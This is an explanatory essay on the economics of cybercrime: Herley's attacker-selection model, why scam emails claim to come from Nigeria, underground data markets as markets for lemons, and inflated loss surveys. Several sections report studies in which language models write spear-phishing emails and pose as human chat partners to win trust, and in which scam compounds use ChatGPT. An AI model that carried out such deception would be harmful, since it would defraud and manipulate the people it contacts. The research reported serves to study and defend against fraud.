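Under the formula, an attacker can be much less choosy if a success is worth thousands of times what a failure costs. He can then tolerate long runs of failure, but only if he has the money to pay for them.

Herley imagined an attacker with $10,000 who spends $20 on each attack, of which one in 1,000 succeeds. He can afford 500 attempts, and the chance that all of them fail is 0.999^500, or about 60%. He will probably run out of money before he finds his first victim, even if each success is worth far more than the $20,000 it costs on average. With twice the budget, he would still have a 37% chance of finding no victims.

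After 500 failures, the attacker also can't tell whether he has been unlucky or has misjudged the business. In one of Herley's examples of such a misjudgement, the attacker thinks he judges people correctly 99% of the time when the true figure is 90%. He also overestimates the density tenfold and the gain fivefold. As a result, his return relative to his costs is almost 7,000 times smaller than he expected.

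A cautious attacker therefore limits how long he is prepared to go without a success. If he wants one in every *k* attacks on average, he stops where the slope of the curve is:

*((1 − d) / d) · (1 / k)*

Suppose one person in 10,000 is viable and a success is worth 1,000 times the cost of a failure. The attacker makes the most money in the long run by stopping at a slope of about 10, which on the main curve means attacking 36% of viable people. If he can't go more than 20 attacks without a success, he has to stop at a slope of 500 and attacks only 0.6% of viable people.

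This restricts a beginner with $10,000 in savings much more than an established gang that can cover a bad month from other income. It would restrict an attacker with a salary or a government budget even less. Herley's conclusion that very large prizes don't make attackers much bolder therefore applies mainly to attackers who are short of money.

### Why say Nigeria?

The model may also explain why Nigerian scammers say they are from Nigeria, which is the question in the title of Herley's paper. In the scam, a stranger writes that he has a fortune he can't get out of his country and offers a share to anyone who helps. The helper then has to pay a series of fees, and the fortune never arrives. Police and researchers call this a 419 scam, after the relevant article of the Nigerian criminal code. Among the emails catalogued on one website, Herley found that 51% named Nigeria as the source of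 the money and another 34% named a different West African country, such as Ghana or Senegal.

Claiming to be from Nigeria seems like a terrible choice for a scammer. When Herley typed "Nigeria" into Google in 2011, "Nigerian Scam" was one of the five suggested searches. A scammer who can invent a stolen fortune, a corrupt official and wicked in-laws could surely claim to be writing from Portugal instead. Herley didn't think the scammer was stupid, since persuading people to send money, often in a foreign language, takes skill.

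Sending mass emails takes a scammer little effort. The slow work starts only when somebody replies, so the attack in the model's sense begins with the reply. People who correspond for two weeks and then become suspicious are false positives who take up much of the scammer's time. He can't see who is gullible, but he can write an email absurd enough that only gullible people will answer it. Anyone who has heard of the scam, searches for it online or asks a sensible relative will ignore the message, so he spends no time on them.

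A less believable scam email can earn more. In an invented example, a scammer emails a million people, spends $15 worth of time on each person who replies, and gets $1,000 from each one who pays. A believable story brings 2,000 replies, and 20 people pay. He takes in $20,000 but spends $30,000 worth of time, so he loses $10,000. An absurd story brings only 200 replies, and 10 people pay. He takes in $10,000 and spends $3,000 worth of time, so he makes $7,000.

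The result depends on the cost of the conversations. If each reply took only $1 worth of time, the believable story would earn $18,000 and the absurd one $9,800. A scammer who could use a language model to handle the correspondence would therefore have less reason to discourage people with an absurd story.

### Habit, poverty or strategy?

Herley's count shows what scammers write but not which emails make money, so his explanation isn't an established fact, though people often repeat it as one. In *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?*, a response published by Cognition and Culture, Umbres called the lack of data on success rates perhaps the paper's weakest point. Beginners might be sending most of the Nigerian emails and earning almost nothing, while a few scammers with better stories take most of the money. A catalogue of known scam emails may also exaggerate how common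 the absurd ones are, since people are more likely to recognise and report those.

Umbres offered simpler explanations too. Scammers may have copied what worked for friends and relatives. That would also explain why some emails name neighbouring countries, where many people have family and ethnic ties to Nigeria. Pretending to be Romanian might cost more than a poor scammer can afford, because a careful victim may ask for local documents or a local bank account. Some victims travel to check that the business is real. Umbres had heard of conmen who received an American in government offices, where one of them posed as a minister. That would be hard to arrange in a country where the scammer knows nobody. Nigeria also suits the story, because foreigners know it has oil money and corruption.

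Umbres suggested checking where the senders really are. If many people outside Nigeria pretended to be Nigerian despite the extra trouble, that would support Herley's explanation. But Umbres admitted that this could have other causes.

Imitation and selection are compatible. If believable emails waste scammers' time, scammers who send them will tend to quit or switch to absurd ones, and beginners will copy those still in business. The absurd story could then survive for Herley's reason even if no scammer thought of it as a filter. But this still requires absurd emails to be more profitable, and nobody has measured whether they are.

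Jakobsson and Yen tested part of the argument in *How Vulnerable Are We To Scams?* (2015). They asked 107 people to look at eight emails and name the main risk in each. Participants did best on two traditional Nigerian scams. On four messages aimed at particular people, such as someone who had placed an advert on Craigslist, between 42% and 63% gave naive answers. This supports the claim that the traditional story puts most people off. It doesn't show that those who remain are more likely to pay, which the theory also requires. Jakobsson and Yen thought the old method probably still worked for some kinds of fraud, but that believable scams were replacing it.

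Jakobsson and Yen also came across a disadvantage of absurd stories that Herley's model leaves out. In a separate experiment on spam filters, they set up three Gmail accounts to answer every scam email, but because of a fault only one did. In that account, 90% of the scam messages reached the inbox, compared with 2% in the others. Jakobsson and Yen concluded that the filter is more likely to let through email from senders who get replies. This is weak evidence, since it comes from three accounts and an accidental fault, but if they are right, a scammer whose story puts people off will also have more of his later emails blocked.

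Bad spelling probably has a different cause from absurd stories, although people often explain both as filters. For *The gift of the gab*, Van Der Zee, Clayton and Anderson (2019) answered fake Craigslist adverts for flats in 2014 and had 44 email conversations with what they believed were 21 scammers. In 98% of the conversations, the scammers made more than one spelling or grammar mistake. They also pasted in standard texts well into the conversation, and ignored at least one question in about two thirds of their emails. One sent the same email three times, and another signed with a different name from the one he had first given. If the mistakes were meant to put off doubtful people, a scammer would want to stop making them once a promising victim was asking how to pay. It seems more likely that these scammers had poor English and were in a hurry.

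The rental scammers' adverts were believable offers of attractive flats at low rents. Van Der Zee and colleagues concluded that advance-fee fraud is no longer limited to stories that only the exceptionally gullible would believe. Herley's model can account for this. People who answer an advert for a flat already want one and expect to pay a deposit, so viable targets are probably much more common among them than among email users in general. Each conversation also takes little effort, because the scammer can paste in standard replies. Rental scammers therefore have less need to drive people away with an absurd story.

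A direct test would need records from scammers who had used both kinds of story, showing how many people replied, how much time each one took and how many paid. None of these studies had such records. Until someone gets them, Herley's answer is a good explanation of how an absurd email could be profitable, but whether scammers send it for that reason is still a guess.

### Wasting scammers' time

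If scammers want to avoid false positives, defenders can create more of them. Volunteers called scam-baiters already do this by pretending to believe the story and keeping the scammer busy. Herley pointed out that decoys reduce the density of viable targets, and that the number of victims falls faster than density. In one of his examples, when density falls tenfold, from one viable person in 100 to one in 1,000, the number of victims falls 45-fold.

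To reduce the density tenfold among a million people, defenders would have to invent nine million more. They would need far fewer decoys if the decoys answered the scam email, because an absurd story doesn't put off someone who replies only to waste the scammer's time. In the invented example, the scammer with the absurd story made $7,000 from 200 replies. If 500 decoys also replied and each took up $15 worth of his time, he would lose $500.

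A decoy hurts a scammer only if it keeps him working. For *Active Countermeasures for Email Fraud*, Chen and Wang (2022) built a mail server that answers scammers automatically. In a month, it drew 150 messages from 130 scammers. That is little more than one message each, so most of them probably wasted very little time on it, especially if they were pasting in standard texts.

In *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026), Satyam, Siadati and colleagues simulated a contest between AI decoys and a scammer who watches for signs that he is talking to one. In their baseline case, he gains an average of 53 points from a conversation with a real victim and loses 32 on one with a decoy. Under Herley's condition for attacking everyone, he needs more than 38% of his contacts to be real, so he should start losing points on average when decoys exceed about 62%. In the simulation, where he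 changes his behaviour as decoys become more common, he started losing when decoys reached between 55% and 60%. The points are modelling assumptions, and Satyam and colleagues warn against reading the threshold as a forecast. In a real scam, it would depend on how much the scammer gains from a genuine reply compared with what he loses on a wasted conversation.

As decoys spread, the simulated scammer became much more suspicious, abandoning fewer than 1% of conversations when decoys made up 5% of his contacts and 78% when they made up 80%. But over most of that range, he still got money from about half of the real victims he reached. The decoys reduced his profits but didn't make real victims harder to deceive, so they would protect the public mainly by leading scammers to give up.

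## What changes when AI writes the messages and holds the conversations?

In April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, the security researchers Schneier and Raghavan (2023) predicted in *LLMs and Phishing* that AI would remove a scammer's reason for putting sceptics off. They argued that scammers get enough replies to their first emails but lack the time to persuade those people to send money, and that a language model can do the persuading. One scammer with a laptop could keep thousands of conversations going at once, in any language. He could also tell a more believable story, which would draw in many people who would dismiss an email from a Nigerian prince. Schneier and Raghavan even thought that the models' habit of confidently making things up would help a scammer improvise.

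In Herley's selection model, using AI to write the messages and hold the conversations mainly reduces *C*, the loss from attacking someone who yields nothing. In a hypothetical example, each victim sends $5,000, and each conversation, successful or not, costs $200 of a worker's time. The scammer breaks even if one in 25 people he talks to pays. If software can hold the conversation for $2, he breaks even at one in 2,500. A more believable story may also raise *d*, the share of people who are viable targets.

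But *C* includes more than labour. Suppose each conversation also uses up $10 worth of phone numbers and fake profiles, which websites keep shutting down. With the software, the scammer then needs about one person in 420 to pay. That is still far easier than before, but most of his remaining cost is for phone numbers and profiles, which a language model doesn't make cheaper.

### Emails written for one person

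Spear phishing, or phishing tailored to a particular person, used to require somebody to research each target. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, tested whether AI could do this instead. They recruited 101 people around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and divided them into four groups. The control group received an adapted spam email. The second group received an invitation to join a research project, which the researchers wrote themselves using published advice on persuasion. For the third group, an AI tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote an email based on it. The fourth group's emails came from the same tool, but the researchers could correct them before they were sent.

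In the control group, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for both the human experts' email and the fully automated emails, and 56% for automated emails that people had checked. The tool mostly used GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 2024 models since replaced by more capable ones. *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams* (Heiding, Schneier and Vishwanath, 2024) describes an earlier trial with 112 people, in which the click rate was 37% for emails written by GPT-4 alone and 74% for expert emails. The emails differed between the trials, so the improvement may not be entirely due to better models.

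The 2026 trial had only about 25 people in each group, too few to show that AI and experts are equally good. The true click rate for the expert email could plausibly be between 35% and 72%. A formatting mistake also turned a large block of text into a link in 11 of the 24 expert emails. Eight of those 11 recipients clicked, compared with five of the 13 who got the email as intended. The difference could be chance, but it leaves some doubt about the expert email's click rate.

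The difference in cost is much clearer. Researching a person and writing an email by hand took the researchers about 34 minutes, while the tool did both for about four cents.

### What a click is worth

Heiding and colleagues then estimated what such emails would earn. They calculated the average revenue from an email as:

*money from a successful fraud × chance of a click × chance that a click leads to money*

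For the first term they used $136, an industry estimate. For the last they found no credible figure, so they borrowed one from legitimate marketing, where a median of 2.35% of visitors do what the advertiser wants. They also tried 0.6% and 7.9%, the lowest and highest averages for any industry. Sending an email cost one cent, or five cents with AI. From the hourly revenue, they subtracted these costs and the wage that the phisher could have earned in an ordinary job, either $34.55 an hour (the US average) or $2.25 (their estimate of the global average). With the median marketing rate, they got these results:

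| Email | Human time per email | Clicked | Hourly profit, US wage | Hourly profit, global wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 15 minutes | 12% | −$33.10 | −$0.80 |
| Human expert | 30 minutes | 54% | −$31.10 | $1.20 |
| AI alone | 1 minute | 54% | $65.70 | $98.00 |
| AI with human help | 4 minutes 24 seconds | 56% | $7.40 | $39.70 |

An AI email and an expert email each bring in about $1.70 on average. AI is more profitable only because it lets the phisher send 60 emails an hour instead of two. Adding human help to the AI lowers profit, because the few extra clicks aren't worth the time.

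Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the tool also costs $16,120, for 260 hours of programming. At the global wage, an attacker would recover this after about 2,800 targets with the highest marketing rate, 9,900 with the median and 46,000 with the lowest. At a US wage and the lowest rate, the attacker would never recover it, because he would lose $11.20 an hour even before paying for the tool.

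These profit estimates are probably much too high. The link in the trial led to a harmless survey, and nobody had to type in a password or send money. A real victim might click and then become suspicious, or the bank might stop the payment. Heiding and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the time needed to turn a click into money. At the median rate, one AI email in 79 brings in $136. If collecting each payment took another two and a half hours, someone who could earn the US wage would make no profit.

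As another check, the same assumptions imply that the generic email would bring in about 37 cents per recipient, whereas spam from the Storm botnet brought in less than a thousandth of a cent per message. Filters blocked much ordinary spam, but the trial excluded any message that they blocked, and its participants were expecting emails. The comparison between AI and human labour is therefore more reliable than the dollar amounts. It is also flawed, however, because the calculation counts half an hour of work for each expert email, while the experts in the trial wrote one email for their whole group.

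Defenders can use the same technology to reduce attackers' revenue. In a test on 381 emails, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recognised 97% of the phishing emails. A filter that blocked that share would cut the average revenue from an AI email from about $1.70 to roughly five cents, which is what the email costs. But only 18 of the test emails were legitimate, too few to show how often such a filter would block genuine email. Attackers would also try to get round it.

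### A week of friendly messages

Schneier and Raghavan were mainly concerned with scams that take weeks of conversation, unlike phishing, which takes one email. In romance-baiting, a criminal builds a friendship or romance by text message, then persuades the victim to invest in a fake cryptocurrency platform. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders, including 115 low-level workers, most of whom had been victims of trafficking. In a division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% made first contact with targets or built up their trust. The other 13% were managers and specialists who took over when it was time to get the money.

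The workers asked about each person's job, family, hobbies and experience with investments, and the team used the answers to decide whether to continue. They looked for people who had money and seemed lonely, responsive and easy to manipulate, and dropped those who were poor, answered rarely or kept expressing doubts. This is the selection that Herley described, but it takes place during the conversation, without an absurd story to put sceptics off.

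Gressel and colleagues tested whether AI could do the trust-building by asking 22 volunteers to chat on WhatsApp with two partners for a week, at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers thought both partners were people, but one was an AI agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. It waited before answering, made small typing mistakes and restarted conversations that had gone quiet. On the seventh day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers, and the human partners persuaded 18%. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more than the human partners, and several praised it as a good listener.

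In a group of 22, those percentages mean ten people and four people, so a few different decisions would have changed the result considerably. Another ten people had dropped out before the end. The requests also differed, with the AI recommending a productivity app and the humans a puzzle game. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, without a professional scammer's experience or a trafficked worker's fear of punishment. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than sending one's savings to a stranger. The study shows that an AI could keep up a friendship for a week with people who had agreed to chat, but it didn't measure how many strangers would have answered its first message or how many would have paid.

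### Workers with chatbots

The available evidence suggests that scam organisations mostly use AI to help their workers. In 34 interviews from late 2024 and 2025, every insider told Gressel and colleagues that workers used ChatGPT daily. Workers pasted in a victim's messages and asked for a reply, a translation or a more polished draft. Some groups were testing ways for one worker to run several AI-written chats at once, but nobody reported a scam that AI ran from beginning to end.

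Reports from 2026 describe much the same arrangement on a larger scale. In the Associated Press's *How global scammers in Myanmar use US tech to fleece people* (2026), Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, whom traffickers had taken to a scam centre in Myanmar, said he chatted with more than 100 people at a time and had four days to make each one fall in love. His records listed some 50,000 targets in one month. Even if he worked 16 hours a day, he had about 35 seconds for each, so he can't have had long conversations with more than a small fraction of them. The compounds still depended on human operators, who used ChatGPT and Gemini to write messages and other software to translate them and suggest replies, according to IBTimes UK's *'Everyone Is a Robot There'*.

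OpenAI found a similar mix of AI and human labour when it banned a network of accounts linked to scams in Cambodia. The network used ChatGPT to write both messages to victims and job adverts for human "chatters". The Hacker News' *OpenAI Disrupts Poipet Scam Network Using ChatGPT Across Multiple Fraud Schemes* (2026) reported that the adverts promised a base salary of $800, with free flights, meals and accommodation. Help Net Security's *OpenAI reveals how criminals used ChatGPT to run scams* (2026) reported that the scammers also used ChatGPT to track workers' debts, fines and salary deductions. Some of the workers may have been there against their will.

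Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to AI models. The insiders gave no figures, but a rough calculation shows how this could be true. If a worker earned $800 for a month of 300 hours and kept 100 conversations going at once, each conversation would cost less than three cents an hour. This estimate combines figures from two different operations and leaves out housing, recruitment and guards. It also depends on AI tools, which could replace the workers but have made it cheaper to keep them by letting each one handle so many chats.

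OpenAI can see only the scammers who use its products. A small group running an openly available model on its own computers could have automated the whole conversation without appearing in OpenAI's reports. Fraud losses don't show whether this has happened either. Satyam and colleagues cite FBI figures of $20.9 billion in cyber-enabled losses in 2025, up 26% in a year, but that total doesn't separate scams that used AI from those that didn't.

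### When the scammer's time is cheap

Defenders have also begun to use language models to hold conversations. Chatterbox, the system in *Victim as a Service* (2025), poses as a victim and can invent obstacles, such as not having an Android phone, to see how a scammer responds. Simpler bots are easier to spot. One scam-baiter interviewed for *Beyond the Prank* (2026) warned that scammers "catch on very quickly" to scripted tools.

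Wasting a scammer's time with an AI decoy hurts him less if he also uses AI. A decoy that once took up $15 worth of his time might cost him a few cents, and the defender has to pay to run the decoy. Decoys can still do more lasting damage by getting him to reveal the bank account where he collects victims' money, because the bank can then close it. Most of the scam-baiters in *Beyond the Prank* counted wasted time as a success, but they also wanted payment details, phone numbers and other information that somebody could act on.

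*Send to which account?* (2025) evaluated an AI system that emailed real scammers to get useful details from them. Satyam and colleagues drew on a deployment with more than 2,600 conversations for their simulation of decoys and scammers. In about 32% of the conversations that properly began, the scammer revealed useful details, after about ten turns on average.

The simulated scammer revealed less when he had more reason to be suspicious. As decoys rose from 5% to 80% of his contacts, the share of decoy conversations that produced payment details fell from 39% to 3.5%, because he ended them sooner. Defenders might therefore use as many decoys as possible to discourage scammers, but would do better with fewer if they want to find scammers' bank accounts. Even if talking to people is almost free, the scammer still has a reason to screen them, because he can lose an account by trusting a decoy.

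A scammer also needs somebody to get the money out of the victim. All the insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed said senior specialists handled this stage, because one mistake could waste weeks of work. If AI brought a gang 1,000 trusting people a month and the gang's specialists could deal with only 50, they would probably choose the richest. The other 950 would escape until the gang trained more specialists or trusted an AI with the last step. Even then, the gang would need bank accounts or cryptocurrency wallets to receive the money, and a way to keep it.

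## Do underground markets for stolen data make money?

A criminal who steals passwords or card numbers can sell them instead of using them himself. In the 2000s, researchers found open chat channels where many people offered such data, along with ready-made phishing pages and hijacked computers. Newspapers and security companies described a mature underground economy in which specialists traded with each other. A thief in such an economy wouldn't need to know how to get money out of an account, because he could sell the password to somebody who did.

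Herley and Florêncio (2009), in *Nobody Sells Gold for the Price of Silver*, thought this made little sense because sellers asked only 50 cents to $12 for a card number, even when the account behind it held thousands of dollars. A seller who couldn't use the numbers should have been able to find a partner who would use them for less than 99% of the proceeds. Herley and Florêncio's explanation draws on a well-known argument about used cars.

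### Akerlof's used cars

The economist George Akerlof showed in 1970 that a market can fail when sellers know how good their products are and buyers don't. Suppose used cars are worth anything from $0 to $10,000 to their owners, with every value equally common, and buyers value each car at one and a half times what its owner does. A car worth $4,000 to its owner is worth $6,000 to a buyer, so both would gain from a sale at $5,000.

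If buyers can't tell the cars apart, all the cars have to sell at the same price. At $8,000, only owners whose cars are worth less than that will sell. Their cars are worth $4,000 to them on average and $6,000 to buyers, so nobody will pay $8,000. If the price falls to $6,000, the owners of the better cars withdraw, and the average car is then worth only $4,500 to a buyer. The same thing happens at any price *p*:

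*what buyers will pay = 1.5 × p/2 = 0.75p*

Buyers are never willing to pay the full price, so nobody sells a car, even though every sale could have benefited both sides. Economists call this a market for lemons, after the American word for a bad car. Buyers can't judge quality, so bad goods drive out good ones.

Trade can survive if buyers value the goods much more than sellers do. If each car were worth three times as much to a buyer as to its owner, the average car on sale at $8,000 would be worth $12,000 to a buyer, so trade would continue. A thief who can't get money out of a stolen account is like an owner who has no use for his car, and will sell at almost any price. A market in stolen data can therefore stay open even when it is full of bad goods.

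### What a buyer gets for 50 cents

The channels that Herley and Florêncio wrote about ran on Internet Relay Chat (IRC), an early chat system that anyone could join under an invented name. They reproduced these 2008 figures from the security company Symantec:

| Offered for sale | Share of offers | Asking price |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account logins | 18% | $10 to $1,000 |
| Card numbers with security code | 16% | $0.50 to $12 |
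| Email passwords | 6% | $4 to $30 |
| Full identities | 6% | $0.90 to $25 |
| Cashing out accounts | 5% | 8% to 50% of the value |

Stolen logins often cost very little, but people who could turn an account into cash asked for up to half of its value. This is partly because banks reverse fraudulent transfers, so a thief needs a money mule, a person who passes on stolen funds through their own account.

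The other reason is that the seller may be lying. A screenshot of a bank balance is easy to fake. Even if the balance is real, the seller may have sold the same password to other people. The buyer could change the password to keep them out, but the bank would then usually email the account's owner. A cheated buyer can't go to the police or reverse the payment, and the seller can come back under a new name.

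The IRC channels had many rippers, the criminals' term for traders who cheat other criminals. On one channel, 22% of the card numbers posted failed a simple arithmetic check that every genuine number passes. That channel's automatic commands for checking whether a card was valid didn't work as advertised, and its operator may have used them to steal the numbers people typed in. Some phishing kits contained hidden code that sent a copy of every stolen password to the kit's author.

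### A tax on every trade

Herley and Florêncio compared the cost of rippers to a tax. In their example, a stolen card is worth $350 to a fraudster if nobody stops him. Banks stop 90% of fraud, so a genuine card number is worth $35 on average. Card numbers sell for $3.50, and buyers want to double their money, so they have to make $7 on average from each number they buy. If *q* is the share of numbers that come from rippers, then:

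*$35 × (1 − q) = $7*

This gives *q* = 0.8, so four out of five numbers are worthless. If buyers purchase 1,000 numbers, they spend $3,500 and make $7,000 from the 200 genuine ones. The sellers of the genuine numbers receive $700, and the rippers receive $2,800.

Nobody knows the real share of rippers, because none of the studies that Herley and Florêncio relied on recorded a completed sale. It can't be worked out from the price either. If banks stopped 98% of fraud, a genuine number would be worth $7, and buyers would pay $3.50 for it even if there were no rippers. The low price shows that buyers don't expect to make much from a stolen card number, but not whether banks or rippers are the main reason.

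Other researchers had suggested that the police could ruin such a market by adding worthless goods. If thieves spend $1 to obtain each number and buyers make $1.50 from it, they can agree on a price of $1.25. If the police offer one fake for every genuine number, the average number is worth only 75 cents to a buyer, which is less than the $1 a thief spends to obtain a genuine one. Herley and Florêncio thought the rippers were already doing this.

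### Gangs and newcomers

A buyer who finds an honest seller has good reason to buy from him again. Criminals who deal only with people they know avoid the ripper tax, so they have lower costs than those who trade with strangers. Herley and Florêncio therefore expected the underground economy to have two tiers. Organised gangs in the upper tier would keep valuable data and use it themselves. The lower tier would contain newcomers, people selling data they can't use, and the rippers who cheat them.

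Some evidence supported this. Researchers had attributed about half of all phishing attacks to a single gang, Rockphish. The Storm botnet's operators also seemed to be sending spam for their own business instead of renting the network to others. But Herley and Florêncio admitted that the upper tier was largely invisible, so they couldn't show how much it earned.

Herley and Florêncio suggested that newcomers stay for the same reason as low-level drug dealers, who accept bad pay for a small chance of getting rich. Even newcomers who earn almost nothing do a lot of harm. A phisher who gets one password from a million emails makes mail providers filter as many messages as a phisher who gets 100. They also argued that security companies make this worse by exaggerating the profits of cybercrime, which attracts more newcomers.

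One such exaggeration came from counting advertisements as earnings. Symantec added up the asking prices of all the card data it saw and got $163 million. It then assumed that each card would lead to $350 of fraud and estimated the potential value at $5.3 billion. Herley and Florêncio assumed instead that a quarter of the cards sold and that buyers took in twice what they paid, which gives about $82 million. They thought even that was too high. The Storm pharmacy campaign brought in $2,732, but counting every advertisement as a sale would have valued it at $8.75 billion.

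They compared the IRC channels to the Klondike gold rush of the 1890s. More than 100,000 people set out for the gold fields and spent about $1,000 each, but together they found only about $50 million worth of gold. Shopkeepers in Seattle sold them at least $25 million worth of supplies.

### A forum that failed and a forum that worked

Criminal markets later moved from IRC to web forums, where members have accounts and can see and rate each other's past behaviour. In *Then and Now* (2016), Allodi, Corradin and Massacci compared two forums and argued that this system could solve the lemons problem, but only if somebody enforces the rules.

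Carders.de was a German-language market for stolen cards and other illegal goods. Hackers published its database in 2010, which gave researchers a year of public posts and private messages. The forum had ratings and a members' area for experienced traders. Entry to that area was supposed to require at least 150 posts and four months of registration, but most members got in with fewer posts. Banned members had higher ratings on average than those in good standing.

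The ratings therefore didn't help buyers avoid cheats. Known cheats received about as many new private messages as ordinary members, which suggests buyers couldn't tell them apart. This comparison has a weakness, because cheats with few customers were less likely to get caught. Still, people did trade on Carders.de. Allodi and colleagues read 50 private conversations and found that 43 were about trades and 27 ended in an agreement, although they couldn't tell how many buyers got what they paid for.

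The other forum was a Russian-language market for hacking tools and services, which Allodi and colleagues called HackMarket.ru to hide its real name. They joined in 2011 and were still members in 2014. Applicants had to prove that they already had accounts on other criminal forums. Only members with more than 30 posts could rate anyone, and they could change another member's rating by at most five points a day. More senior members generally had higher ratings, and scammers had lower ones.

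HackMarket also held trials. A buyer who felt cheated had to submit evidence, such as chat records or proof of payment, and the seller lost automatically if he didn't reply within seven days. Other members could give evidence before an administrator decided. The forum banned one seller who never replied in a dispute over $390. It banned another who argued for 29 days about $2,800 but couldn't prove his case. A third, accused of keeping $1,400, showed that he had never collected the payment and wasn't punished.

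A ban costs a seller money if he can't easily return under a new name. Suppose he earns $50 from an honest sale and $200 if he cheats the buyer. On IRC he can cheat, change his name and do it again. On a forum where his reputation brings in ten sales a month, cheating earns him an extra $150 once, but the ban costs him $500 every month afterwards. He might still cheat if he planned to retire or if a buyer offered him an unusually large deal.

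Forums can also provide escrow, in which a third party holds the buyer's money until the goods arrive. This stops a seller from taking the money and sending nothing, but it does less to stop him from selling the same password to ten people, because the password may work the first time each buyer tries it.

Allodi and colleagues had much less data on HackMarket than on Carders.de. They couldn't read its private messages, and they described only three trials in detail. The two forums also specialised in different goods. Someone who rents out a hacking tool has to keep it working every week or lose his customers, while a stolen card may be useless after a few purchases. Some of HackMarket's success may therefore have come from what its members sold rather than from its rules.

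### How one answer becomes $10 billion

Claims that cybercrime was enormously profitable often relied on surveys of victims. Florêncio and Herley showed in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* how a few answers can determine the result of such a survey. If researchers question 1,000 people to estimate losses in a population of 200 million, each respondent represents 200,000 people. One respondent who claims to have lost $50,000 therefore adds $10 billion to the national estimate.

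Exaggerated answers don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero but there is no limit to how much someone can claim. In 2006 the US Federal Trade Commission surveyed almost 5,000 people about identity theft and discarded two implausible answers. Including them would have added $37.3 billion and more than tripled the estimate. False reports distort estimates more when a crime is rare. If 1% of people are victims and 1% invent a loss, up to half of the reported cases are false.

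A large survey can also include very few victims of a particular crime. One company questioned 4,000 people, of whom 4.25% had suffered identity theft, and 1.7% of those had lost their data through phishing. Its findings about phishing therefore came from about three people.

Surveys can also underestimate losses, even if everyone tells the truth. Suppose 2,000 people in a population of 200 million lose $1 million each, for a total of $2 billion. A survey of 1,000 people has about a 99% chance of missing all of them. If it includes one, the estimated total will be $200 billion.

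This criticism doesn't apply to every large figure. The FBI's total of $20.9 billion for 2025 adds up reported losses without scaling them up, so a false claim of $50,000 adds only $50,000. But the total covers many kinds of online crime, and much of the money is unrelated to the sale of stolen data.

### Counting a spammer's orders

In *Show Me the Money*, Kanich, Weaver and colleagues measured criminal revenue by buying goods from online shops that advertised through spam and comparing the order numbers. The shops numbered their orders in sequence, so if a researcher received order number 1,000 on Monday and 1,024 on Friday, other customers had placed 23 orders in between.

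In early 2011, Kanich and colleagues used this method on seven sellers of counterfeit medicines and three sellers of counterfeit software. The ten businesses together received about 120,000 orders a month. The researchers multiplied the orders by the prices of popular products and estimated that the largest pharmacy took in about $2.4 million a month, and all ten businesses together almost $10 million.

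Some orders must have failed because a bank refused the payment, which would make these estimates too high. But Kanich and colleagues also assumed that every customer bought only one product in the smallest size, which would make them too low. They could check one pharmacy against leaked accounts from its payment processor, which recorded $609,000 in sales over 27 days, or about $58 per order, close to their estimate of $57. After refunds, payment fees and commissions for the spammers, the pharmacy had about $270,000 left to pay for the drugs and its other costs.

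These figures contradict extreme claims about cybercrime income in both directions. An IBM representative had claimed that a single botnet earned almost $2 million a day, while the researchers' earlier measurements of the same botnet suggested at most $9,500 a day. But a pharmacy that takes in $2.4 million a month has substantial revenue, and Kanich and colleagues criticised Herley and Florêncio for arguing that many cybercrimes were unprofitable without having measured what they earned.

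Other estimates from the time were also modest. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* cites a review by Ross Anderson and colleagues, which found that a botnet responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners $2.7 million. Fake antivirus software brought in about $97 million worldwide. Scammers who sent emails pretending to be a friend stranded abroad made about $10 million.

Victims and bystanders lose far more than criminals gain. In a presentation about the same research, Clayton (2020) put the cost of purely digital crimes at about ten cents per person and the cost of defending against them at about $100. The abstract of the 2019 update, which Schneier (2019) quotes in *The Cost of Cybercrime*, gives a defence cost in the tens of dollars, still at least a hundred times the cost of the crimes. Older frauds that had moved online, such as bank fraud, cost tens of dollars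 per person.

### Running the servers

Cybercrime depends on people who keep the botnets, websites and payment systems working. In *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues interviewed people who ran booters, services that knock websites offline for a fee, and studied discussions on criminal forums. They found that much of the work resembled an ordinary computer support job, and that low-paid contractors did a lot of it. According to a summary on the Light Blue Touchpaper blog (2020), workers spent much of their time looking after customers, avoiding the police and finding new servers when hosting companies banned them.

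Such services let people without technical skills commit crimes, but running them takes daily work. Collier and colleagues found that boredom led some workers to burn out and some services to close. Like Herley and Florêncio, they compared these workers to low-level drug dealers who hope to earn more later. The owners may earn more than the workers. Herley thought people who sell services to other criminals probably keep much of the money in cybercrime, as the Seattle shopkeepers did in the gold rush.

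### Which markets are markets for lemons?

The lemons account fits the IRC channels well, and Carders.de almost as well. Buyers there couldn't check the data before paying, sellers had little to lose by cheating, and the data soon became worthless. The account fits HackMarket much less well, because members could lose a reputation that was worth money. It hardly applies to spam-advertised pharmacies, which sold to the public and took card payments that customers could dispute with their banks.

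Moving to a forum wasn't enough to make a market work, since Carders.de was a forum too. In 2023, Campobasso, Rădulescu and colleagues wrote in *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep* that it was still unclear which forum markets mattered. HackForums, a large English-language forum, began recording members' contracts after members complained of scams. Trade became concentrated within a few months of the forum making this compulsory, according to the University of Cambridge. We would expect this if buyers prefer sellers with a track record, and it makes trading harder for newcomers even on a forum that works.

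Stolen data can also sell in an organised market. In a doctoral dissertation, Campobasso studied Genesis, a marketplace that sold the passwords and browser data buyers needed to impersonate particular victims. Criminals often collect such data with infostealers, programs that copy whatever a victim has saved in a browser. Campobasso judged Genesis a mature market and thought its goods could give attackers a convenient way into the organisations they target. Ransomware gangs are among the buyers of access to company networks, and they can demand ransoms far larger than the value of a stolen card.

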